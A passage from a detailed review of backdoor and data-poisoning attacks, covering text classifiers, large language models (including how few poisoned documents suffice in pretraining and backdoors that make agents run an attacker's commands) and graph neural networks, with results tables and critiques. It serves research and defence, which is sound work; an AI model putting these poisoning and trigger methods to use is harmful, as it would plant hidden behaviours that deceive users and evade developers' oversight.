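The grammar and style triggers, which succeeded more than 90% of the time in their original papers, did far worse under these conditions on two of the three data sets. The low poisoning rate and the correct labels both contributed to the drop, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% on SST-2 brought the structure trigger's success rate to only 49.9%. BITE's advantage on hate speech is within the variation between runs. On the other data sets, its advantage depends on reading the whole training set, because the attacker needs to know which words are already associated with the target class.

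### Poisoning the texts that a model finds hard

Kirci and Gursoy kept the same triggers but changed which texts receive them. Earlier attacks chose texts at random, whereas their attacker uses his surrogate model to estimate p for every text in the target class. The "Minimum" strategy selects the texts with the lowest p, which the surrogate would confidently assign to the wrong class. These texts have the largest 1 − p, so they should add the most weight to the trigger. Some may have been mislabeled by annotators, in which case the attacker benefits from false labels without changing any himself. Two other strategies choose texts with p just above or just below 0.5.

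Kirci and Gursoy poisoned 2% of the training data and tested four triggers (a sentence, rare words, Bible style and sentence structure) on three data sets and four victim models. Over the 48 combinations, the average attack success rate was 42.2% with random selection, 55.2% and 53.1% with the two strategies that select samples near the boundary, and 67.7% with the Minimum strategy. Minimum was the best of the four strategies in half of the combinations.

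Some of Minimum's advantage over random selection may come from failed training runs. Random selection scored exactly zero in six combinations, and in all six the victim's clean accuracy was 49.9% on SST-2 or 86.0% on hate speech. SST-2 has two classes of nearly equal size, so a model can reach 49.9% by giving every sentence the same answer, and the repeated 86.0% suggests the same failure on hate speech. Without these six combinations, Minimum's average advantage shrinks from 25.5 points to about 19.5. Two random-selection results for the structure trigger on hate speech also match the SST-2 results exactly, probably because of a copying error.

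The length of the text mattered a great deal. These are the results against BERT:

| Trigger (2% poisoned, correct labels) | SST-2, random | SST-2, Minimum | IMDB, random | IMDB, Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 76.3% | 74.0% | 10.0% | 62.0% |
| Rare words | 93.1% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 93.9% |
| Bible style | 28.0% | 30.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| Sentence structure | 36.3% | 55.3% | 40.7% | 95.3% |

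SST-2 sentences average 19 words and IMDB reviews average 234. With random selection, inserted text works much better on the short sentences, while the style trigger works much better on the long reviews. A likely reason is that one odd word is a tiny part of a long review, whereas a change of style affects all of it.

The surrogate has to resemble the victim's model. On IMDB, with an inserted sentence as the trigger, the attack on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, had a 90.3% success rate when the texts were selected using a BERT surrogate and 5.0% when they were selected using an LSTM.

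Kirci and Gursoy also compared Minimum with BITE on three of the victim models. The best of the four triggers beat BITE on every data set, but an attacker has to choose a trigger before knowing which will work best. The four triggers' average result was better than BITE's on both sets of film reviews and worse on hate speech. On SST-2, the best trigger against BERT was rare words, which BITE was meant to improve on. Minimum requires the attacker to read the whole training set, which is realistic for a public data set but much less so for a company's private e-mail.

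### Backdoors that take effect after a delay

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored model that counts the triggered texts it receives and starts giving the attacker's answer only once the count is high enough. In the experiments, a text counted if it contained exactly two of four rare words, and the backdoor activated after about 500 such texts. It then succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered texts across four data sets. Accuracy on texts without the trigger was less than one percentage point below that of a BERT model with no backdoor.

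A poisoned data set could not produce this behaviour in an ordinary classifier, which retains no information about earlier texts. The attacker instead alters the model file during packaging or distribution, adding a small program that keeps the count. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker controls neither the victim's training data nor any later fine-tuning, although in their experiments they also trained BERT on data in which 10% of the texts were poisoned. Reloading the model resets the count to zero unless the attacker arranges otherwise.

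The design almost guarantees the high success rate, because the added program raises the target class's score by 100 when the backdoor opens, while ordinary scores lie between about −10 and 10. Ding and colleagues also argue that a delay makes common words usable as triggers, but they tested only rare ones, because standard success measures work poorly for common words. A common trigger would ruin the model's accuracy as soon as the backdoor opened, so the delay would only postpone discovery.

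### How researchers measure stealth

Most of the attacks in this section are better disguised but somewhat less successful. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes triggers based on grammar and style as less effective than trigger words. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the disguise works, which researchers have measured in several ways.

Perplexity is the cheapest measure. Zhou and colleagues calculated it for the same data sets under different attacks:

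| Text | AG's News | SST-2 | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 107 | 359 | 2,270 |
| Rare words inserted | 155 | 694 | 1,755 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2,208 | 3,098 | 8,800 |
| Sentence structure changed | 250 | 238 | 406 |
| Generated sentence added (NURA) | 74 | 140 | 302 |

A low average perplexity doesn't show that poisoned texts look like the rest of the data, which is what a defender would want to know. NURA's poisoned texts have lower perplexity than the real ones, but predictable language lowers perplexity, and a language model wrote NURA's triggers. On OLID, even texts with nonsense words inserted have lower perplexity than untouched ones. Real offensive messages are full of slang and odd spelling, so an unusually smooth text could attract attention among them.

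Counting grammar errors catches some bad paraphrases. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, SCPN's rewrites of SST-2 sentences that fooled BERT averaged 3.2 errors, compared with 1.15 for the style rewrites. But a grammar checker would miss a paraphrase like "When he got no movement, he had no idea", which is grammatical but has lost the content of the original film review.

*Hidden Killer* calls its paraphrases, which use sentence structure as the trigger, barely distinguishable from normal samples. But when Gupta and colleagues had people judge poisoned SST-2 sentences, the structure trigger looked most suspicious, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.61 for BITE and 0.57 for Bible style. It was also the worst at preserving the original label, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.78 for BITE and 0.80 for Bible style. Gupta and colleagues suspect that long and complicated sentences can't be forced into a single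 template. They present BITE, their own attack, as stealthy, but it looked more suspicious than the style trigger.

These readers judged how single sentences looked among clean ones, and Gupta and colleagues say they assume a developer who reads some of the data. A more careful developer could count words, since the z-score that guides BITE's attacker is just as easy for a defender to compute. A reader could not tell from a sentence like "I just really don't like this film" that "just" has become far too common in positive reviews.

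The table below sets the main results side by side. Those of Gupta and colleagues and of Kirci and Gursoy are for BERT.

| Trigger | Labels | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure (Qi and colleagues) | False | 20–30% | Above 90% | SST-2, OLID, AG's News |
| Sentence structure (Gupta and colleagues) | Correct | 1% | 30.9%; 78.3% | SST-2; hate speech |
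| Bible style (Gupta and colleagues) | Correct | 1% | 17.0%; 55.3% | SST-2; hate speech |
| Many common words, BITE (Gupta and colleagues) | Correct | 1% | 62.8%; 79.1% | SST-2; hate speech |
| Sentence structure in hard texts (Kirci and Gursoy) | Correct | 2% | 55.3%; 95.3% | SST-2; IMDB |
| Bible style in hard texts (Kirci and Gursoy) | Correct | 2% | 30.7%; 99.0% | SST-2; IMDB |
| Generated sentence, NURA (Zhou and colleagues) | False | Some or all texts; attacker runs the training | 93.8–94.3% | SST-2, OLID, AG's News |
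| Rare words with a delay (Ding and colleagues) | False | 10%, plus an altered model file | 98.7–100% after the delay | SST-2 and three sets of online posts |

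## Experiments on language models: how many poisoned texts are needed

An LSTM or a fine-tuned BERT model learns one task from one labelled data set. Many developers now classify text with a large language model instead, a network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They can fine-tune the model on labelled examples, as with BERT, or leave it unchanged and put a few labelled examples in the prompt. *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attacks by whether the attacker trains all of the model's weights, a small part of them, or none.

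Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, draws on the public web, where outsiders can publish. The training set is so large that poisoning even a tiny share of it would take a lot of text. This protects the model only if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of poisoned texts. Dai and Chen's dose table can't show which it needs, because their clean training set always had 10,000 reviews, so the number and share of poisoned reviews rose together. An experiment that distinguishes the two has to vary the amount of clean data as well.

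### 250 documents in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount, to vary the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They repeated each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

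The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. They had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered the text noticeably garbled if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

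With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. Earlier pretraining experiments were based on the assumption that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model.

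"Near-constant" is a loose term here, because the experimenters tried only three numbers of poisoned documents. The minimum lies between 100 and 250 for every model, so it could double from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the results. The results do rule out the twentyfold increase that would be needed if the attack required a fixed share of the training data. The models also acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

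Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The choice of trigger probably matters too. Adding clean text gives the model no counterexamples to the backdoor if the trigger is a string that never occurs in such text. With a common word as the trigger, the counterexamples increase with the amount of data, as the BERT experiments by Li and colleagues suggest, so the share of poisoned texts may still matter.

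In experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned texts the model had seen. Packing many poisoned texts into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

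They also resumed training from copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, using only poisoned texts. All three copies acquired a strong backdoor within four steps, regardless of how much clean text they had been trained on. Four steps at 1,024 texts each is about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than 250, though an attacker who spread them out would probably need fewer.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

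Most people who build a text classifier fine-tune an existing model, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. In one, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But the added examples were harmless instructions. The data always contained as many harmful requests with correct refusals as poisoned examples, so the experiment did not test whether a much larger number of refusals would counteract the poisoned examples.

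A second experiment avoids this problem. Through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the experimenters trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions in German when the trigger was present and in English otherwise. Every clean example was a question with an English answer, so each one was relevant to the choice of language. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, many of the results for the largest set come from a single run.

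Souly and colleagues had a program search for a formula that fits these results. With n for the size of the data set and β for the number of poisoned examples, it found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Without poison the exponent is 1 and the rate is 2/n, close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves the rate towards 100%. Solving for the number of examples that gives a success rate s yields

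β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ) / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the data set appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little influence. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β by about 17%. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy. For these two sizes, the formula gives 32 and 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiment needed, probably because the published 0.9 is rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation. For the Pythia experiments, the best formula didn't contain n.

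The victim's training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, but 90 when the step size was 16 times smaller.

### What the count depends on

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the models were much smaller than frontier models. None of these experiments tested text classification. Choosing one word from a short list of labels should be easier to learn than changing language, but this is a guess.

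Later work supports the focus on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but shows that the number needed varies. The experiments in *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model issue a hidden command to outside software. The 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, and success became common only from about 1,000. Even poisoning 49% of the examples was not enough if the count was too low, and success showed no steady trend as the share changed. The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the model misbehaved without it. The share therefore still limits how well an attacker can hide, because a defender could easily notice such misbehaviour.

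*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the effect of poisoning also depends on what the clean data contain. The experiments fine-tuned models on data meant to give them a particular persona. With the poison held at 600 examples, adding clean examples could strengthen the effect. In another test, the training set always had 5,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The model learned the persona when the clean data were of the same kind as the poison, but almost never did when the clean data were general instructions.

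Poisoning that aims at general damage follows a different rule. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the relative rise in a model's perplexity on clean text is approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the pretraining data, and a depends on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Adding clean data lowers ε and with it the damage. This fits the difference between the two goals: a backdoor needs the model to learn one rule for a rare situation, whereas general damage has to compete with everything else in the data.

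### Backdoors in classification by prompting

A user who classifies text by putting examples in a prompt does not train the model further, so the user has no training set for an attacker to poison. The company that supplies the model can still be the attacker. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, using models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters.

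A sentiment classification prompt might contain "Input: Terrible Acting. Sentiment: Negative", a second example with a positive label, and then the new review followed by "Sentiment:". The model compares the probabilities of "Negative" and "Positive" as the next word. Another user might ask whether the critic would recommend the film, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers. The provider doesn't know which prompt a user will write, so the backdoor has to work however the user phrases the task. It also must not affect other tasks, such as translation, or users will notice that something is wrong.

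The attacker starts with an ordinary pretrained model, writes clean and triggered examples in one prompt format and fine-tunes the model on them. If θ stands for the original weights and θ̂ for the new ones, the attacker minimises

classification loss on the mixed examples + λ · ‖θ̂ − θ‖

The second term penalises distance from the original weights, to preserve the model's other abilities. Kandpal and colleagues found that it also helped the backdoor work with other prompt formats. They then tested the models with wordings that the attacker had not used, and with four examples in each prompt:

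| Task in the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues | Success, 1.3 billion parameters (before the attack) | Success, 2.7 billion (before) | Success, 6 billion (before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment, 2 classes | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topics, 4 classes | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Types of question, 6 classes | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

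The attack on encyclopedia topics failed in the two smaller models. The largest model had the highest success rate on three of the four tasks, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model had the highest on the fourth, news topics. On sentiment, Kandpal and colleagues tried 12 new wordings, and the backdoor in the largest model succeeded more than 90% of the time with each.

The backdoor tended to work best with the prompt wordings that gave the highest accuracy on clean text. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one is therefore likely to pick one that also makes the backdoor more effective. Adding the trigger to the examples in the prompt while keeping their correct labels weakened the backdoor, but a user would have to know the trigger to do this.

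As a side effect, the sentiment backdoor reduced the 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on news topics from 82% to 60% and cut its score for translating German into English by more than half. In these experiments, as in those of Kurita and colleagues on BERT, the attacker runs the training, so the success rates don't show how much poisoned text an outsider would need.

### A topic as the trigger

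Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are public test sets, and look for training data that will raise their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who exploits this by offering poisoned data that improve a model's score.

Wu and colleagues ran their sentiment experiments on TweetEval, a collection of tweets labeled negative, neutral or positive. The trigger was a topic, artificial intelligence, and the target class was "negative". Ordinary texts about AI can set off such a backdoor, so nobody has to insert a trigger. Of the 10,000 training examples, 1,000 were texts about AI falsely labeled negative. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, and measured the attack's success on 300 new texts about AI that were not negative.

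In the simplest scenario, the attacker supplies the training data and does not change the benchmark. In three others, the attacker poisons the benchmark's test set. To get a better score, the developer then trains on the test examples themselves, on a language model's paraphrases of them, or on such paraphrases after a filter has removed close copies. In the last scenario, the attacker controls both the training and test sets and words the instruction so that it reveals the correct label.

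| Scenario in the experiments by Wu and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy, Qwen | Benchmark accuracy, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set, untouched benchmark | 56.5% → 73.8% | 52.0% → 72.6% | 99.67%; 100% |
| Training on the poisoned test set | 50.5% → 99.96% | 46.8% → 100% | 100%; 100% |
| Training on paraphrases of it | 50.5% → 83.0% | 46.8% → 89.5% | 100%; 100% |
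| Training on filtered paraphrases | 50.5% → 80.5% | 46.8% → 88.9% | 100%; 100% |
| Attacker controls both sets | 58.1% → 99.96% | 53.2% → 100% | 100%; 100% |

The gains are measured against a model with no fine-tuning for the task. Clean tweets would also have raised the score, and probably by more, since the gain on the untouched benchmark shrank as the experimenters added poison. The gains therefore give a developer a reason to train on sentiment data, but not to choose the poisoned set over a clean one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any developer would adopt the data. They also ran each configuration only once.

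When Wu and colleagues tested smaller doses on Qwen, 100 poisoned examples were enough for at least 99% success if the developer trained on a separate training set. If the developer trained on the test set or its paraphrases, the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time, even with 200 poisoned examples. Those 200 came from only 50 different texts, each repeated or paraphrased four times. Wu and colleagues suspect that the 50 texts covered too little of the topic for the model to recognise it elsewhere. For a trigger as broad as a topic, the number of distinct texts may be a better measure of the dose than the number of training examples.

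A topic is also hard to remove by rewriting. In a related test on multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing by three language models preserved the AI topic in more than 99% of cases but removed every rare trigger word. The poisoned sentiment texts had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for the clean ones, so a filter for odd, high-perplexity text caught none of them. A filter for unusually smooth, low-perplexity text might have caught many. If the 300 test texts were as smooth as the poisoned ones, the models may have responded partly to the style and not only to the topic.

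### Persistence through later training

A developer usually trains a language model in several stages, so a backdoor from an early stage has to survive the later ones. Kandpal and colleagues pretrained their models for 400,000 steps and found that 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text removed most of their backdoors. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on books cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as before the attack. The rate fell to 13% after fine-tuning on web pages, but only to 37% after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles.

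The language-switching backdoors tested by Souly and colleagues weakened slowly when pretraining continued on clean text, and much faster when fine-tuning taught the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar fine-tuning reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the attacker's chosen behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would not know which examples to write. The order of the training data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards nearly erased the backdoor.

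There is conflicting evidence on how model size affects poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned web discussions made models favour one name over another without any trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

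In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the success rate rose with model size, reaching 92.7% at 4 billion parameters. This measure counts a prompt as a success if the attack works at least once in 32 attempts. The backdoor also survived three later stages of training on clean data. In a single run with a rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, the success rate was 1.4% by the same measure.

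## Experiments on graph classifiers

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a social network, the nodes are accounts, and an edge can join two accounts that follow each other. A graph classifier gives one label to a whole graph, such as "toxic" for a molecule. To classify a single account this way, researchers extract its ego network, made up of the account, its contacts and the edges among them.

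The classifier is usually a graph neural network. It starts with a vector of features h for each node, such as the type of atom or the node's degree, which is its number of edges. It then combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours, several times over. A simple version of one round is

h_v(k+1) = σ( W(k) · ( h_v(k) + Σ h_u(k) ) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, training adjusts the weights W(k), and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If W and σ changed nothing, a node with the value 2 and neighbours with the values 1 and 3 would have the value 6 after one round. After two rounds, each vector also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. After the last round, K, the network combines the vectors of all the nodes, for example by adding them up, and computes the label from the result:

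h_G = Σ h_v(K)

This sum does not depend on the order of the nodes, and graphs in the same data set differ in size, so a graph has no fixed position like the dark corner of the image where *BadNets* put its bright pixels. But the edges among a few nodes determine which vectors the network adds together, and the network can learn to respond to a pattern of edges wherever it occurs. An attacker can therefore use a small subgraph as the trigger.

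### Random subgraphs as triggers

Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested this idea in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2021). To poison a graph, they picked t nodes at random, replaced the edges among those nodes with the trigger's edges, and changed the graph's label to the target class. They assumed that the attacker can poison part of the training set but knows nothing about the victim's network.

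The number of nodes t is the trigger size. If the trigger has e edges, its density is the share of its node pairs that an edge connects:

density = 2e / ( t(t − 1) )

Five nodes form ten pairs, so a five-node trigger with eight edges has a density of 8/10 = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call the poisoning rate the poisoning intensity.

A subgraph in which every pair of nodes is connected would be distinctive, but a defender could search for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated random subgraphs, connecting each pair of nodes with the same probability. They compared these with subgraphs from two methods that imitate real networks. One starts from a ring of nodes and rewires some edges, and the other adds nodes one at a time and tends to connect each to nodes that already have many edges. The random subgraphs worked better on all three data sets, probably because the natural-looking ones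 resemble parts of the clean graphs. Common words have the same weakness when used as triggers in text. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) describes later work on recurring graph patterns, which also found that a trigger's frequency affects the attack.

Two of the data sets concern fraud. In one, each graph consists of a Bitcoin transaction and the transactions that exchanged money with it, and the label is "illicit" or "licit". In the other, each graph is the ego network of a fake or genuine Twitter user. The third, COLLAB, contains the collaboration networks of physicists in three fields. The default trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph and a density of 0.8, and the default poisoning rate was 5%.

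| Data set | Training graphs | Average number of nodes | Nodes in the default trigger | Poisoned graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 438 | 11.5 | 3 | about 22 |
| Twitter | 987 | 63.1 | 13 | about 49 |
| COLLAB | 3,321 | 73.5 | 15 | about 166 |

With a larger trigger, 30% of the average number of nodes per graph, the backdoored model classified 90% of triggered fake Twitter accounts as genuine, and its clean accuracy was 0.03 lower than the clean model's. This drop is approximate, because the paper also reports 0.03 for the 20% trigger, where its tables imply 0.02 or 0.04.

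Zhang and colleagues also measured how often graphs from other classes ended up in the target class when the trigger was missing from the training data, the test data or both:

| Data set | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 40% | 51% | 45% | 78% |
| Twitter | 19% | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| COLLAB | 25% | 52% | 37% | 75% |

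Rewiring a fifth of a graph can change even a clean model's prediction. For text, Shen and colleagues proposed subtracting the clean model's attack success rate on triggered inputs from the backdoored model's. Doing the same for graphs leaves 58 percentage points on Twitter, but only 27 on Bitcoin and 23 on COLLAB. The Bitcoin trigger has three nodes, so it is at most a triangle, which ordinary graphs may well contain.

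The backdoored model also classified 28% of unmodified fake accounts as genuine, compared with 19% for the clean model. As with the speed-limit signs in *BadNets*, accuracy fell more in this class than on average.

The Twitter model may have learned to treat an unusually dense cluster as a sign of a genuine account, rather than learning the exact subgraph. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random trigger for every graph, the success rate was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. They suggest that the triggers were structurally similar, perhaps even identical in shape. Identical shapes are unlikely with 13 nodes, but all the triggers were unusually dense. When they put the trigger on nodes that were already densely connected, success fell to 28%, no better than for fake accounts without a trigger. On the other two data sets, however, the trigger's position made little difference.

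### The fraud data and working systems

A 30% trigger on Twitter covers 19 accounts, or 171 pairs. In a graph of average size and density, creating it would mean adding roughly 65 mutual follows and removing about 18 among randomly chosen accounts. The owner of a fake account can't arrange this if the contacts are real people. Someone who runs a ring of fake accounts could, but would have to build a similar cluster around each account they wanted to protect. The random choice may also include the central account and remove some of its edges, which would drop the accounts at the other end from its ego network. Smaller triggers are more realistic but easier to stop. On Twitter, a defence that takes a majority vote over randomly subsampled copies of the graph weakened the 20% trigger but not the 30% one.

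The Bitcoin experiment has a similar problem. A criminal can choose where to send his own money, but he can't rewrite past transactions between other people. Zhang and colleagues edited the stored graphs without making any payments or changing any accounts.

They also assumed that the attacker chooses the labels, for instance because he controls the users who supply the training graphs. But people labelled the Bitcoin transactions by hand, and a money launderer who contributes transactions would not normally decide how investigators label them.

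The classifiers were weak even without poisoning. Their clean accuracy was 73% on Bitcoin and 71% on Twitter, where the two classes are about equal in size, and the only feature of each node was its degree. The clean Bitcoin model labelled 40% of illicit transactions as licit, so a criminal could often get past it without an attack. A company could add features such as account age or payment amount, and the experiments do not show whether a subgraph would still outweigh them. Unlike Souly and colleagues, who worked with text, Zhang and colleagues did not hold the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean ones, so it is unclear whether 49 poisoned Twitter graphs would still be enough among a million clean ones. The fraud data do show that a graph network can learn a backdoor from a few dozen falsely labelled graphs.

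### Placing the trigger where it matters least

Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, chose where to put the trigger using GNNExplainer, a program that estimates how much each node contributes to a trained network's prediction. They put the trigger on the least important nodes, expecting that a defender would be less likely to notice it there. Attacks on malware detectors also use explanation tools, but to choose feature values for a trigger.

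The tests used two types of graph network, GIN and GraphSAGE, on molecules classified by whether they cause mutations and on Facebook activity graphs. The trigger size was 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, and the poisoning rate was 5%.

| Data and network | Success, random nodes | Success, most important nodes | Success, least important nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
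| Molecules, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Facebook, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Choosing the least important nodes instead of random ones changed the success rate by at most about five points. The type of network mattered far more, with gaps of 15 to 36 points between GIN and GraphSAGE. Xu and colleagues suggest that GIN learns the trigger better because it represents graphs more powerfully.

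The claim of stealth is untested because the experiments did not include a detector. A node that is unimportant to a clean model can become important once it is part of the trigger and the model has learned the backdoor. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a detection score that relies on this effect.

### Triggers fitted to each graph

A fixed subgraph may suit some graphs better than others. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Graph Trojaning Attack, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each graph. The attacker alternates between training a pre-trained graph network and training the generator. This moves the vectors of triggered graphs towards those of ordinary graphs in the target class, while keeping the vectors of untouched graphs close to the ones the clean network gave them. The attacker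 must then get the victim to use the altered network, as in Kurita and colleagues' attack on BERT.

Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, assumed an attacker who controls only the data. Their attack, TRAP, uses no subgraph. It adds or deletes five edges in each graph, and these can be anywhere. To choose them, the attacker trains a surrogate model on clean data and calculates the gradient g(u,v), which shows how the loss on the false label would change if the connection between nodes u and v became stronger. Each pair gets the score

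S(u,v) = g(u,v) · ( 2a(u,v) − 1 )

where a(u,v) is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an existing edge has a gradient of 0.3. The edge raises the attacker's loss, its score is 0.3, and deleting it should help him. A missing edge with a gradient of −0.5 scores 0.5, and adding it should help even more. The attacker changes the five pairs with the highest scores and gives the graph the target label.

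Yang and colleagues compared TRAP with the two earlier attacks by training new networks on data poisoned at a rate of 5%. The results below are for a graph convolutional network (GCN), the same type as the surrogate.

| Data | Clean accuracy before the attack | Success, fixed random subgraph | Success, Graph Trojaning Attack | Success, TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 67.4% | 83.6% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
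| Fingerprints | 82.4% | 29.6% | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| Proteins | 72.0% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| Function calls in Windows programs | 83.2% | 49.1% | 11.8% | 75.9% |

The Graph Trojaning Attack did badly on the last two data sets, but this test removed its control over the victim's model. The fixed subgraph was at a disadvantage on the large graphs because it always had five nodes, which is 0.6% of an average program graph and far below the 20% that Zhang and colleagues used. The trigger's small size can't explain the result on fingerprints, though. Those graphs average only nine nodes, so the trigger covered more than half of a typical graph and still failed 70% of the time.

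Yang and colleagues poisoned data using a GCN surrogate, and the attack also worked on three other types of network, with success rates from 55.6% to 100%. When the victim networks' layers were twice as wide as the surrogate's, the rates across all four types ranged from 44.4% to 98.3%. The 100% rate was for GraphSAGE on molecules, where the clean model's accuracy was only 59%, compared with about 55% for always predicting the more common class.

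TRAP's success rates may also overstate the backdoor's effect. The attacker picks the edits that push a clean surrogate model towards the target class, so the edits are adversarial perturbations as well as triggers. A victim's model with no backdoor would probably misclassify some of the edited graphs too.

### Correct labels

All these attacks use false labels, and Xu and colleagues named attacks with correct labels (clean-label attacks) as future work. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) lists a clean-label attack on graph classification from 2023. Graph networks usually train on the same kind of loss as text classifiers, so a correct label should weaken a subgraph trigger for the same reason it weakens a trigger word.

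*BadImplant* (2026) describes an earlier attack that puts subgraph triggers into correctly labelled graphs that are hard for a model to classify, much as Kirci and Gursoy did with texts. *BadImplant* extends subgraph attacks to several target classes, so the attacker can choose one when using the backdoor. Other clean-label work includes *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) and *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

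### Plausible node features

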